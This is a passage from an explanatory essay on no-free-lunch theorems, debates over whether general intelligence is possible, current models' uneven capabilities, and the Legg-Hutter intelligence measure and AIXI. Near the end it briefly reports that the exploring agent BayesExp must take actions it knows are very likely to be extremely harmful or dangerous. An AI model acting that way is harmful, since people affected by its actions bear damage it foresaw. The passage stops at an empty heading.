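A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked. Suppose the data are a thousand match results, as unpredictable as coin flips. A program that already contains the results can win by a thousand bits. A program that contains a million random bits unrelated to the matches gains nothing from them, although a bound based on program length would allow it a lead of about a million bits.

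No one can reliably produce such a rival without the information, either. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a limit for any process that writes a predictor using r bits of new instructions, the information in q and any number of coin tosses. Apart from another small constant, the chance that I exceeds r by 20 bits or more is at most about one in a million. They assume that all physical processes are computable, in which case the limit also applies to engineers.

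In the puzzle, accessibility distinguishes between the two classes. A short program can settle on f(x) = x from the single case f(4) = 4. To single out the cubic rule that early, a program would need to contain information equivalent to the other cases. This gives us a reason to prefer f(x) = x, but a learner that already had the cubic rule in its notes might not share it. The choice depends on what the learner starts with, and the theorem does not show that one starting point suits the world better than another.

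The guarantee also has a technical limit, since it bounds the predictor's logarithmic loss but not its number of mistakes. By Putnam's argument, there is a sequence on which the predictor guesses wrong every time, although one of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" would make at most 500 mistakes in 1,000 guesses on it. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, because no program with access to q could generate the sequence that defeats their predictor.

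They call algorithmic information theory, the study of program length and complexity, the basis of the only known answer to the no-free-lunch theorem about past problems. That seems too strong, since Schurz gives the same kind of answer for a finite list of methods without that theory. Their contribution is to include every program among the competitors and to identify what information a program would need to do better. Everything learned from experience becomes part of q, but the rule for weighing programs comes before experience and is not supplied by it.

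### What a sceptic may still say

A sceptic can accept all of these guarantees and still doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow, because they compare learners with a model's best rule or with accessible rivals. If the world stops having patterns tonight, the best accessible predictor will fail along with the others. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that we cannot be sure the world has any structure.

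A prior that favours short programs can explain why a learner should not expect sunrises to stop on any particular day. A program that predicts sunrises up to day n and darkness afterwards has to specify n, which takes many bits for most large values of n. After a long run of sunrises, Solomonoff induction therefore gives darkness tomorrow a very low probability. A sceptic can correctly reply that this describes how the learner weighs programs and implies nothing about the sun.

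But the same doubt applies to every belief that goes beyond present observation. The no-free-lunch count covers unobserved cases in the past and present as well as the future. A geologist who finds shells on a mountain and infers an ancient sea is also filling in unobserved cases. If all ways of filling them in have equal weight, the shells are no evidence of a sea.

Memory cannot justify an inductive bias either. Cosmologists discuss *Boltzmann brains*, hypothetical observers that form by chance out of disorder, with false memories of an orderly past, and dissolve almost at once. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that someone without an inductive bias would have to conclude that she is probably a Boltzmann brain, whatever the universe is like. They even imagine an observer who can choose the laws of physics, provided that entropy never decreases, and who knows the initial state of one gigabyte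 of her own memory. She gives equal weight to all states of everything else. She can record some measurements, but her beliefs can never move more than a gigabyte of information away from complete ignorance, so she can never infer that large-scale order exists around her.

The sceptic's argument therefore applies to all inference about the unobserved, not just to machine learning or to one inductive bias. Anyone who trusts the geologist, or her own memory of breakfast, already gives some unobserved possibilities more weight than others. To object to a particular learner's bias, she would need a reason to think that it suits the world less well than her own.

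## Whether the theorems rule out general intelligence

Every learner needs an inductive bias, and a bias that helps with some problems hurts with others. Several researchers have concluded from this that no intelligence can be general. That is true in one sense of "general" but not in another, and much of the dispute comes from people using the word differently.

### Three meanings of "general"

In the most demanding sense, a general intelligence would be the best at every possible problem. In search, it would never need more queries than a rival on any function, and would need fewer on some. It would then need fewer queries on average over all functions, which the search theorem rules out.

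In a weaker sense, a system is general if it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. It would count as general even if it took a million years to learn to recognize a cat.

In the everyday sense, general intelligence means *broad intelligence*, the ability to do well, or learn to do well, on a wide range of problems that arise in the actual world. Someone who can cook, drive, calm an angry customer and learn accounting has a fair amount of it. Broad intelligence comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of it and still be hopeless at many things.

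### The impossibility argument

The argument from the theorems has three premises:

1. A general intelligence does better than chance on average across all possible problems, with every problem weighted equally.
2. No algorithm does better than chance on that average.
3. Every intelligence, human or artificial, works by some algorithm.

These premises imply that no general intelligence exists. The second is the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds under the conditions described earlier, and most AI researchers would accept the third. The first is a definition, and whether it is a good one depends on what "general" means.

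A system that was the best at every problem would satisfy the first premise, but a system that could learn anything computable would not have to. The prediction theorem concerns errors on inputs the learner has not seen, whereas a learner can be general in this second sense however much data it needs. For example, a learner that memorizes labels will eventually know every label in any finite table, but until then it can only guess the ones it has not seen.

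Broad intelligence does not satisfy the first premise either, because patternless problems dominate the average and nobody expects a broad intelligence to solve those. We could change the premise to "a general intelligence does well on a wide range of the world's problems." But the second premise would then have to be that no algorithm does so, and no theorem implies that.

The theorems do imply that every intelligence specializes, but only in the very weak sense that its success on some problems is offset by failure on others. A system that could master every science would still be a specialist in this sense, because it would rely on the regularities that make science possible.

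### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet's 2017 essay, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, attacks the idea of an intelligence explosion. It opens with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 description of that idea. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines.

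The theorem was only one of Chollet's reasons for rejecting this. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet calls intelligence "situational" and describes the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. Chollet also asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. These points don't depend on the theorem. Aaronson dismisses Chollet's use of the theorem but finds some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay.

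Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, answers that the problem humans solve, though not fully general, is much more general than the one an octopus solves, which is why humans have walked on the Moon and octopuses have not.

The Arbital article also argues that if such a theorem prohibited machine intelligence, it would prohibit human intelligence, which plainly exists, since the human brain is a physical system too.

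Chollet could accept this, because he does not consider humans general either. But his position would then be a much weaker argument against machines. If people count as specialists, a machine could be the same kind of specialist and better at everything people do, and the theorem would not rule this out. The argument from human brains is also limited, because it shows that machines could in principle do as well as people but not how much better they could do.

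### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialized. For example, he said people play chess badly compared with computers because they do not have enough memory to explore many lines of play.

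Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that, because of the theorem, any practical, finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. But he argued that brains are "extremely general", because their architecture could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and AI foundation models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealized general-purpose computers. On chess, he found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented the game at all.

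Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weaker than it sounds, because a system that can run any program can't necessarily learn any program. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it can't play chess until someone installs a chess program. By Putnam's argument, every predictor that a computer can run fails on some computable sequence, however much data it gets, so no such system can learn everything computable from examples.

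A slightly weaker claim is true. Suppose each pattern comes from a program that stays within a fixed time limit per step. A learner that tries all programs in order, gives each one that much time, and predicts with the first that fits its data will make only finitely many mistakes. The sequence that defeats this learner takes longer than the limit to generate, because its program has to run the learner itself. But such a general learner is of little practical use. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits, so it could take far longer than the age of the universe to find a 200-bit program.

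Goldfeder and colleagues deny Hassabis's charge that they confuse the two ideas. They argue that humans have neither universal intelligence nor the ability to adapt to any computable task. Even if brains are approximate Turing machines, they write, people can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are limited. They add that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

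Arithmetic supports the claim about the size of that space. Sixty yes-or-no inputs have 2⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, so there are 2 to the power of 1.15 × 10¹⁸ rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination. A brain that could store 10¹⁵ bits could represent at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ of these rules, which is fewer than one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁸.

However, a brain with a thousand times as much memory would still represent fewer than one in 2 to the power of 10¹⁷ of the possible rules. Almost all of these rules are patternless tables with more than 10¹⁸ entries, which nobody has any use for. The share of possible rules that a system can represent is therefore a poor guide to how broad its intelligence is. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess is better evidence of breadth than his point about Turing machines, because evolution did not prepare people for it.

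### The definitions that Goldfeder and colleagues reject

The same paper sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. It also sorts them by whether they cover all tasks, all important tasks, everything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. It then requires a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess.

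It rejects definitions from Legg and Hutter, Hassabis, Chollet's later work, OpenAI, and research groups led by Dan Hendrycks and by Meredith Ringel Morris. It lists one failure for each definition but notes that some have several.

| Whose definition | What it asks for | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks's group | The versatility and skill of a well-educated adult | Not consistent |
| Hassabis | Nearly any cognitive task that humans can do | Not consistent |
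| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | Not consistent |
| Morris's group | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not consistent |
| Morris's group | A wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible |
| OpenAI | Better than humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable |

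The paper poses a dilemma for six of the seven definitions. If a definition covers everything computable, the paper calls it infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorem and limited resources. If it covers less, the paper calls it inconsistent, because the system it describes would not truly be general. The dilemma works only if "general" has to mean "universal", which it doesn't in ordinary English. A general hospital, for example, treats a wide range of illnesses but not all of them.

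Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is a dispute about words. They answer that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field, and that the belief that humans are general has led people to make imitating humans the goal. That may be a good reason to choose a different name, but it isn't evidence that what people call general intelligence is impossible.

The paper proposes that the field aim for *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and can adapt to useful tasks they cannot do. The proposed measure is how quickly the system learns new tasks. Such a system would be more broadly intelligent than any person. The theorems do not rule it out, and the paper does not suggest that they do.

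### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues present their argument about energy as another way to frame the no-free-lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument. The theorem doesn't account for energy or running time, and under it all methods perform equally well when averaged over all problems. The energy argument is that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among more and more tasks, the amount per task shrinks towards zero, so specialists do better than generalists on the tasks that matter.

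This assumes that every task needs its own share. A child learns one method, adding one column at a time and carrying, that works for all 10²⁰ ordered pairs of ten-digit strings. The hours she spent learning come to almost zero per sum, but that doesn't make her answers less accurate.

The tasks in most sets are related, but less closely than sums are. Suppose ten tasks each take 100 hours of practice and all require the same 300 hours of background study. Ten specialists need 10 × 400 = 4,000 hours in total. One generalist needs 300 + 10 × 100 = 1,300 hours to reach the same level on every task. If the ten specialists had to share those 1,300 hours, each would get 130, which is too few to finish the background study.

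But a specialist who spends all 1,300 hours on one task gets 1,000 hours of practice, ten times as much as the generalist gets on that task. If practice still helps after the first 100 hours, the specialist will be better at it. Goldfeder and colleagues have this comparison in mind when they write that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either. They are probably right when the systems cost the same and extra effort still brings improvement. This doesn't mean that specialists are the cheaper way to get many tasks done.

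The example also supports a modest version of the energy argument. With 10,000 hours, the generalist could learn only 97 tasks. Similarly, no finite system can master infinitely many tasks that each take some practice. But a system that can learn whichever task comes up next doesn't need to master them all in advance. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, which is why they prefer definitions based on learning.

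Another argument comes from computational complexity. Planning problems become intractable in the worst case, and a specialist can avoid the worst cases by restricting the environments and goals it handles. This is a real advantage, but a generalist can exploit the same restrictions once it recognizes what kind of problem it has, and the hardest cases remain hard for both.

### When sharing helps and when it hurts

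Data can be shared as well as study time. Suppose ten bakers have similar ovens, and each wants to know the best setting for her own. The best settings typically differ from their average by 5 degrees, and an estimate from a single bake is typically off by 20 degrees. Each baker could use only her own results, all ten could use one setting based on everyone's results, or each could combine her own results with everyone's in the best proportion. The typical error of each method, in degrees, would be as follows.

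| Bakes per oven | Own results only | One shared setting | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

With four bakes each, the bakers do much better by sharing one setting, because each baker's results are too noisy to show how their oven differs from the others, but with a hundred bakes each, sharing more than doubles the error. In this model, one shared setting beats separate ones exactly when the ovens differ by less than the typical error of a baker's own estimate. So a specialist has the greatest advantage over a system that gives the same answer for every task when there is plenty of data on the specialist's task.

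The best combination beats both alternatives in each row, but it requires a correction for every oven and a good estimate of how much ovens differ. A neural network with too little capacity may be unable to store these corrections. Goldfeder and colleagues call the resulting problem *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes the network worse at another. This happens because training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors, and two tasks may require opposite changes to the same weight. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure.

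### Generalists that use specialists

Some large models send each query to only a small part of the network. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that one undivided network can't do everything well. They allow that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization" in this way.

This concession is important because the argument was supposed to count against general systems, and a system with specialized parts is still one system to whoever uses it. The system also needs some way to pick the right part, but this can add little loss. By the earlier bound for mixtures, not knowing which of a thousand predictors to follow adds less than ten bits to the total loss. A mixture does have to run all thousand predictors, though, which takes more computation than selecting and running only one.

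A generalist can also build separate specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues compare generalist systems to generalist organisms, which have traits suited to several environments but never the ideal combination for any one. People have no fur, but they can live in the Arctic because they make coats.

The same reasoning applies to chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are bad at the game, since writing a program that plays far better than the champion Magnus Carlsen is no longer particularly difficult. But people write those programs, and a person using one can beat Carlsen. The limits of unaided human play are therefore not limits on what human intelligence can achieve at chess.

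The theorems still apply to a generalist with tools, since the generalist and its tools together are still an algorithm. But if a generalist can produce specialists, there is much less need to choose between the two, as the energy argument assumes one must.

### Uneven success in current models

General-purpose AI models now prove new mathematical results, write software and design proteins, but they are much better at some of these tasks than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 percent of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

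The theorems do not explain this gap, because they would apply equally to agents that were good at serving models and bad at monitoring training. They also do not set a ceiling at 46 percent, which was twice the figure from seven months earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find that such abilities are becoming harder to measure.

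Different abilities seem to improve together. Willison (2026) quotes a remark that OpenAI's best model at mathematics need not be its best at jokes, but that model size alone explains much of the variation in performance. This suggests that the same resources support many abilities at once. It does not show that a model of a fixed size can add abilities without a tradeoff, and breadth can be expensive to use. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers' coding agents cost up to $23,000 a day.

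Protein design is a more direct test of Goldfeder and colleagues' claim, because specialized models exist for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes general-purpose models designing proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, reports that 35 of the 322 proteins tested in the lab bound to their targets. Success varied a lot even within this task: 18 of the 35 bound to one target and only one to another.

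The results against specialized models were mixed.

| Task | OpenAI's model | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed part | 43.7% (unreleased internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a specified fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Fitting a small molecule to a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Designing proteins that bind in the laboratory | 10.9% (GPT-6.2) | 19% (RFdiffusion) |

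The last row compares separate experiments, so it is only a rough guide. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 also scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the first task, where the internal model did better. In the laboratory experiment, the 10.9 percent result came from a general model working with specialized models, which supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

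Goldfeder and colleagues chose protein structure prediction as their main example of a task that rewards specialization, citing the success of the specialized system AlphaFold. OpenAI's models are still weak at predicting whole structures from sequences, which fits this view. But on several related tasks, a GPT-6 model, which also writes software, outperformed models built only for proteins. This counts against a general rule that specialists win, but not against the claim that they win when systems use equal computation. The GPT-6 model presumably took far more computation to train than RFdiffusion, and a specialist trained with as much might outperform GPT-6.

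Other systems fall between the two extremes. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a model that handles text and protein sequences together, replacing separate models for understanding proteins and designing them. The model's designers are assuming that these tasks share enough structure to make one model worthwhile.

### Broad is not universal

People and current models are evidence that broad intelligence is possible, but not that universal intelligence is. Even if GPT-6 mastered many more fields, it would still do no better than chance at predicting coin tosses, and Putnam's argument would still apply to it.

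The tasks people use to test models are also far from a random sample of possible problems. They come from one world, people chose them because they matter to people, and many rely on the same language, mathematics and code. Success on forty such tasks is a reason to expect success on another like them, but it provides little evidence about tasks with a different structure.

Even within familiar fields, a model may score well because the answers were in its training data. OpenAI acknowledges that memorization may have affected some of its protein benchmarks. Memorization is less of a concern for the laboratory results on new proteins, because the training data could not have included whether those proteins would bind.

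## Measuring intelligence across all environments

Any numerical measure of how broad an intelligence is has to give each problem a weight. The best-known proposal includes every problem a computer can simulate and gives simpler problems more weight.

### The Legg and Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter start from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula for it is

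Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over all environments μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent's policy, and Υ (a capital upsilon) is its score.
- E contains every environment that a computer program can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. An environment may involve chance, provided that a program can compute the probabilities.
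- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in μ, from the first step onwards.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ in bits, measured on the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)).

The weights add up to at most 1, so every score lies between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter expect the chess computer Deep Blue to score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A simple program that tries actions and repeats those that earned reward would score higher. Legg and Hutter also reject the objection that the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible, because the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over problems and their measure does not use one.

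The weights are the most disputed part of the formula. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. Hibbard objects that the razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in the formula are questions for the agent. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more.

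### A ranking that reverses

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. In the third, which comes from Legg and Hutter, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times the resting reward.

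One agent, the repeater, repeats whichever action last earned a reward. The other, the planner, experiments for longer and looks two steps ahead, which loses it some reward when the best strategy is simple. The table shows each agent's expected reward in each environment and the length of each environment's program on two reference machines.

| Environment | Repeater | Planner | Bits on machine 1 | Bits on machine 2 |
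|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same button | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Alternating buttons | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 | 1 |
| Slide | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |

On machine 1, the weights are 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16. The repeater scores 0.45 + 0.0375 + 0.0125 = 0.50, and the planner scores 0.44. On machine 2, the first two weights are swapped, so the repeater scores 0.28 and the planner scores 0.52. The agents are the same, but their ranking reverses because one program is two bits longer and another is two bits shorter, and each two-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of four.

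### Hibbard's two results

In one of Hibbard's results, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. The result uses a finite model in which an environment is a table that gives the next state, observation and reward for each state and action. All tables with the same number of states have equal weight, and no environment ever returns to an earlier state.

To prove this, we take one state and one action, and group the tables that differ only in the reward for that action in that state. The agent behaves the same way in every table in a group until it takes that action there, so it is equally likely to take it in each table. Since it can do so only once, each possible reward comes up equally often. The same holds for every state and action, so each reward is equally common at each step under any policy.

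For example, suppose an agent walks through two rooms, choosing one of two doors in each. Each door gives a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 16 ways to assign the rewards. The agent's first door gives a 1 in eight of them. Its second door also gives a 1 in eight, whether the agent always goes left or switches sides after getting a 0. If the second room were the first one again, remembering which door gave a 1 would help, just as it helped the commuter who could take a good route twice.

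Hibbard argues that the physical universe meets the condition on states, because the second law of thermodynamics prevents it from repeating itself exactly. People still learn from experience because they meet situations similar to earlier ones. If all environments are weighted equally, that similarity doesn't help an agent predict what comes next, so he concludes that a useful measure needs weights that let agents predict the future from the past.

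Program length can provide such weights, but Hibbard's other result shows how easily someone can rig them. Suppose we want chess to dominate the measure. We build a reference machine with three rules:

- The program "1" runs chess.
- A program that starts with between one and nine 0s followed by a 1 never halts.
- A program that starts with ten 0s runs the rest of its bits on an ordinary computer.

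This machine is universal, since it can run anything the ordinary computer can by using ten extra bits. Chess has a one-bit program, so its weight is 1/2. The weights on the ordinary computer add up to at most 1, and the ten extra bits divide them by 1,024, so all other environments together weigh less than 0.001. An agent's score is therefore half its performance at chess, plus less than 0.001. Deep Blue scores close to the maximum, while a brilliant learner that can't play chess scores close to zero.

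Any weighting of infinitely many environments must give some of them more weight than others. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score.

### An agent afraid to explore

Hutter's theoretical agent *AIXI* has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. It extends Solomonoff induction from prediction to action by taking, at each step, the action with the highest expected reward under its mixture of computable environments. Like Solomonoff induction, it cannot be run on a computer. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, still treat such "Universal AI" as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

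AIXI's behavior depends on its reference machine, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly this can turn out. They pick any computable policy, such as "always pull the left lever", and define an environment that behaves as AIXI's original prior predicts as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, the reward is zero forever. They then build a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2, for a small ε. The new prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

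An agent with this *dogmatic prior* can't discover its mistake by following the policy. The punishing environment and the original prior make identical predictions as long as the agent obeys, so no observation changes their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains 99 percent sure that disobedience leads to permanent punishment, so it expects less than 0.01 from any other action. If the left lever gives a reward of 0.2 each time and the right lever would give 1, the agent pulls the left lever forever. It would abandon the policy only if it came to expect less than about 0.01 from obeying.

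The policy can be absurd. Leike and Hutter describe a task that gives a point for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. An AIXI agent held to this policy by the threat does worse than random guessing. If the agent cared only about its next reward, the threat would not affect it and it would predict well.

### Scores near the top and the bottom

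These priors also affect the measure, since a policy's score is simply its expected reward under the prior. Leike and Hutter prove three results about how far the score can move:

- An AIXI with a suitably bad prior gets a score as close as we like to the lowest possible one, if someone else's reference machine determines the score.
- An ordinary AIXI gets a score close to zero on a suitably chosen reference machine, although other policies score close to 1 there.
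- Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes as close as we like to the top score on some reference machine.

The proof of the middle result is the simplest. AIXI has to take some first action. We define an environment that always gives zero reward after that action and the maximum reward after any other. If this environment has a weight of 0.99, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

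Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, under which every policy has the same expected reward. Suppose rewards count only for the first 20 steps and the agent has two actions, left and right. The prior is built on a new machine that reads the first 20 bits of a program as a list of instructions to swap or not swap the agent's action at each step, then runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine. All 2²⁰ lists have the same weight, so pressing left is equally likely to count as left or right, and so is pressing right.

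Legg and Hutter therefore don't fully answer the no-free-lunch objection by using non-uniform weights. All agents can tie under non-uniform weights too, as Igel and Toussaint found for search algorithms. The indifference prior is odd, though, because its machine has no programs shorter than 20 bits, and the tie is no longer guaranteed if rewards count for longer while the machine stays the same.

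### Why Pareto optimality excludes nothing

We might try to judge policies without weighting the environments. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI is Pareto optimal whatever its reference machine, so this seems like an achievement that doesn't depend on a prior.

Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal as well. If policy B does better than policy A in one environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. We can define another environment that reproduces this history, then gives maximum reward forever if the agent takes A's action and no reward if it takes any other. B does worse than A there, so B does not do at least as well as A everywhere. The argument applies even if A always pulls the worse lever. The second environment needs only finitely many states,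 so every policy is still Pareto optimal when we consider only fairly simple environments.

### Why a constant is harmless for prediction but not for action

The usual defence of Kolmogorov complexity is that switching reference machines changes it by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that theorists therefore treat the choice of machine as mostly unimportant and prove only theorems that hold for all universal machines.

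This works for long-run prediction. A pattern that takes a 150-bit program on the ordinary computer takes at most 160 bits on Hibbard's chess machine, so the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's mistakes rises from 150 to 160, which hardly matters over a million guesses. The predictor receives the correct outcome after every guess, whatever it guessed, so the data eventually outweigh a bad prior. But as Sterkenburg warns, two machines can still give different predictions at any particular point.

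Data helps an agent less, because the agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy accurately. The agent stuck on the left lever correctly predicts that lever's rewards, but it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief about the right lever.

Some mistakes also can't be undone. Suppose an agent must walk through one of two doors, with a reward at every later step behind one and nothing behind the other. On machine 1, the program that puts the reward behind the left door is five bits shorter than the one that puts it behind the right, so the odds favor the left door 32 to 1. On machine 2 it is five bits longer, so the odds favor the right door 32 to 1. An AIXI built on the wrong machine chooses the wrong door and never gets a reward. A spectator predicting which door has the reward would make the same error, but would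 get only one prediction wrong. A constant number of extra mistakes is harmless only if the loss from each is limited.

Legg and Hutter describe a similar case in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Each "Yes" wins a note, except the thirteenth, which gets the player shot. Legg and Hutter argue that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer, since nothing in the player's experience suggests otherwise, and that intelligence should mean choosing what is most likely to succeed. This view is reasonable, but which choice is most likely to succeed depends on the prior.

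In an environment where an agent can always get from any state to any other, it can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite a proof that a Bayesian agent approaches the best possible performance if it considers only such environments and plans further and further ahead.

In other environments, the agent needs a reason to explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. BayesExp, an agent that also explores deliberately, has an average performance that approaches the best still available in every computable environment, whatever its reference machine. But the best still available may be poor, since an agent that has fallen into an inescapable pit is already doing as well as any agent can there. Leike and Hutter add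 that BayesExp must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

### Looking for a natural machine

Hibbard's chess machine looks contrived, so one reply is to allow only natural machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank, and suggest limiting the machine's complexity. But nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles the choice. Markus Müller looked for one by letting universal machines simulate each other, with shorter translators more likely, and asking how often each machine would come up in the long run. Leike and Hutter report that this process has no stable distribution.

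Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. Someone still has to pick the standard, and the requirement doesn't exclude every bad machine. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine with ε of about 0.001 can run the ordinary machine's programs with a ten-bit translator. In the other direction, the translator needs little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine and the enforced policy. A policy of doing nothing has a very short description.

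*Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) considers requiring measures of intelligence to be symmetric. Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test with such a symmetry in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, where each environment has a second version with the sign of every reward reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that does nothing, scores zero on average because it loses in one version exactly what it gains in the other. This rules out some absurd top scorers, but the ranking of agents that do respond to rewards can still change when the environments are weighted differently.

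Legg and Veness used BF, a programming language with eight basic symbols, as their reference machine. They generated random programs and let agents interact with the resulting environments. Over 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order, with random action lowest, several simple learners in between, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, highest. The results were similar when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order in which it delivered observations and rewards. This suggests that a simple machine chosen without much thought can still give sensible results. But Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tested only one language, and their evidence that the test worked was its agreement with what they already believed about the agents.

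Hibbard recommends an ordinary programming language with numerical operations for a measure that reflects our world, because numbers describe much of physics and make it easy to recognize similar situations. Rathmanner and Hutter observe that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing how to encode other machines as input, and that it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is. Both suggestions make the choice easier to discuss but don't eliminate it.

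### Fixing the machine by convention

We could also agree on a machine. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses a language model as the machine. In the test, an AI system has to continue a sequence such as "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro". The rule, "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", has a short description on a machine with built-in knowledge of geography and a very long one on a machine with no built-in knowledge.

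The difficulty of a question has two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to encode a hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence, with fewer bits for wording that is more probable under the model. The second is the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the model then uses to work out the answer. With Qwen3-14B as the reference model, difficulty predicted success well across twelve AI systems, with a rank correlation of −0.79.

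Hernández-Orallo repeated the test with two other reference models. The table gives the difficulty, in bits, at which each system's fitted success rate falls to one third.

| Reference model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 105 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 153 | 160 |
| Phi-4-14B-reasoning | 97 | 125 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 is ahead with the first reference model and behind with the other two. Each reference model certified its own set of 32 to 51 questions, so chance or differences between the questions may explain some of this. Still, it shows how a convention about which reference model to use can affect a ranking, unlike a convention to use metres. Switching from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, so it never changes which of two planks is longer.

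### Stating the prior

A more modest reply is to report the prior with every score, as in "0.52 on machine 2". This gives up the claim to neutrality and lets readers see which environments counted most.

Averaging over many reference machines doesn't restore neutrality, because it requires choosing how much weight to give each machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over the machines and proves that this yields the same class of priors over sequences as ordinary Solomonoff induction.

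### Measuring how efficiently an agent learns

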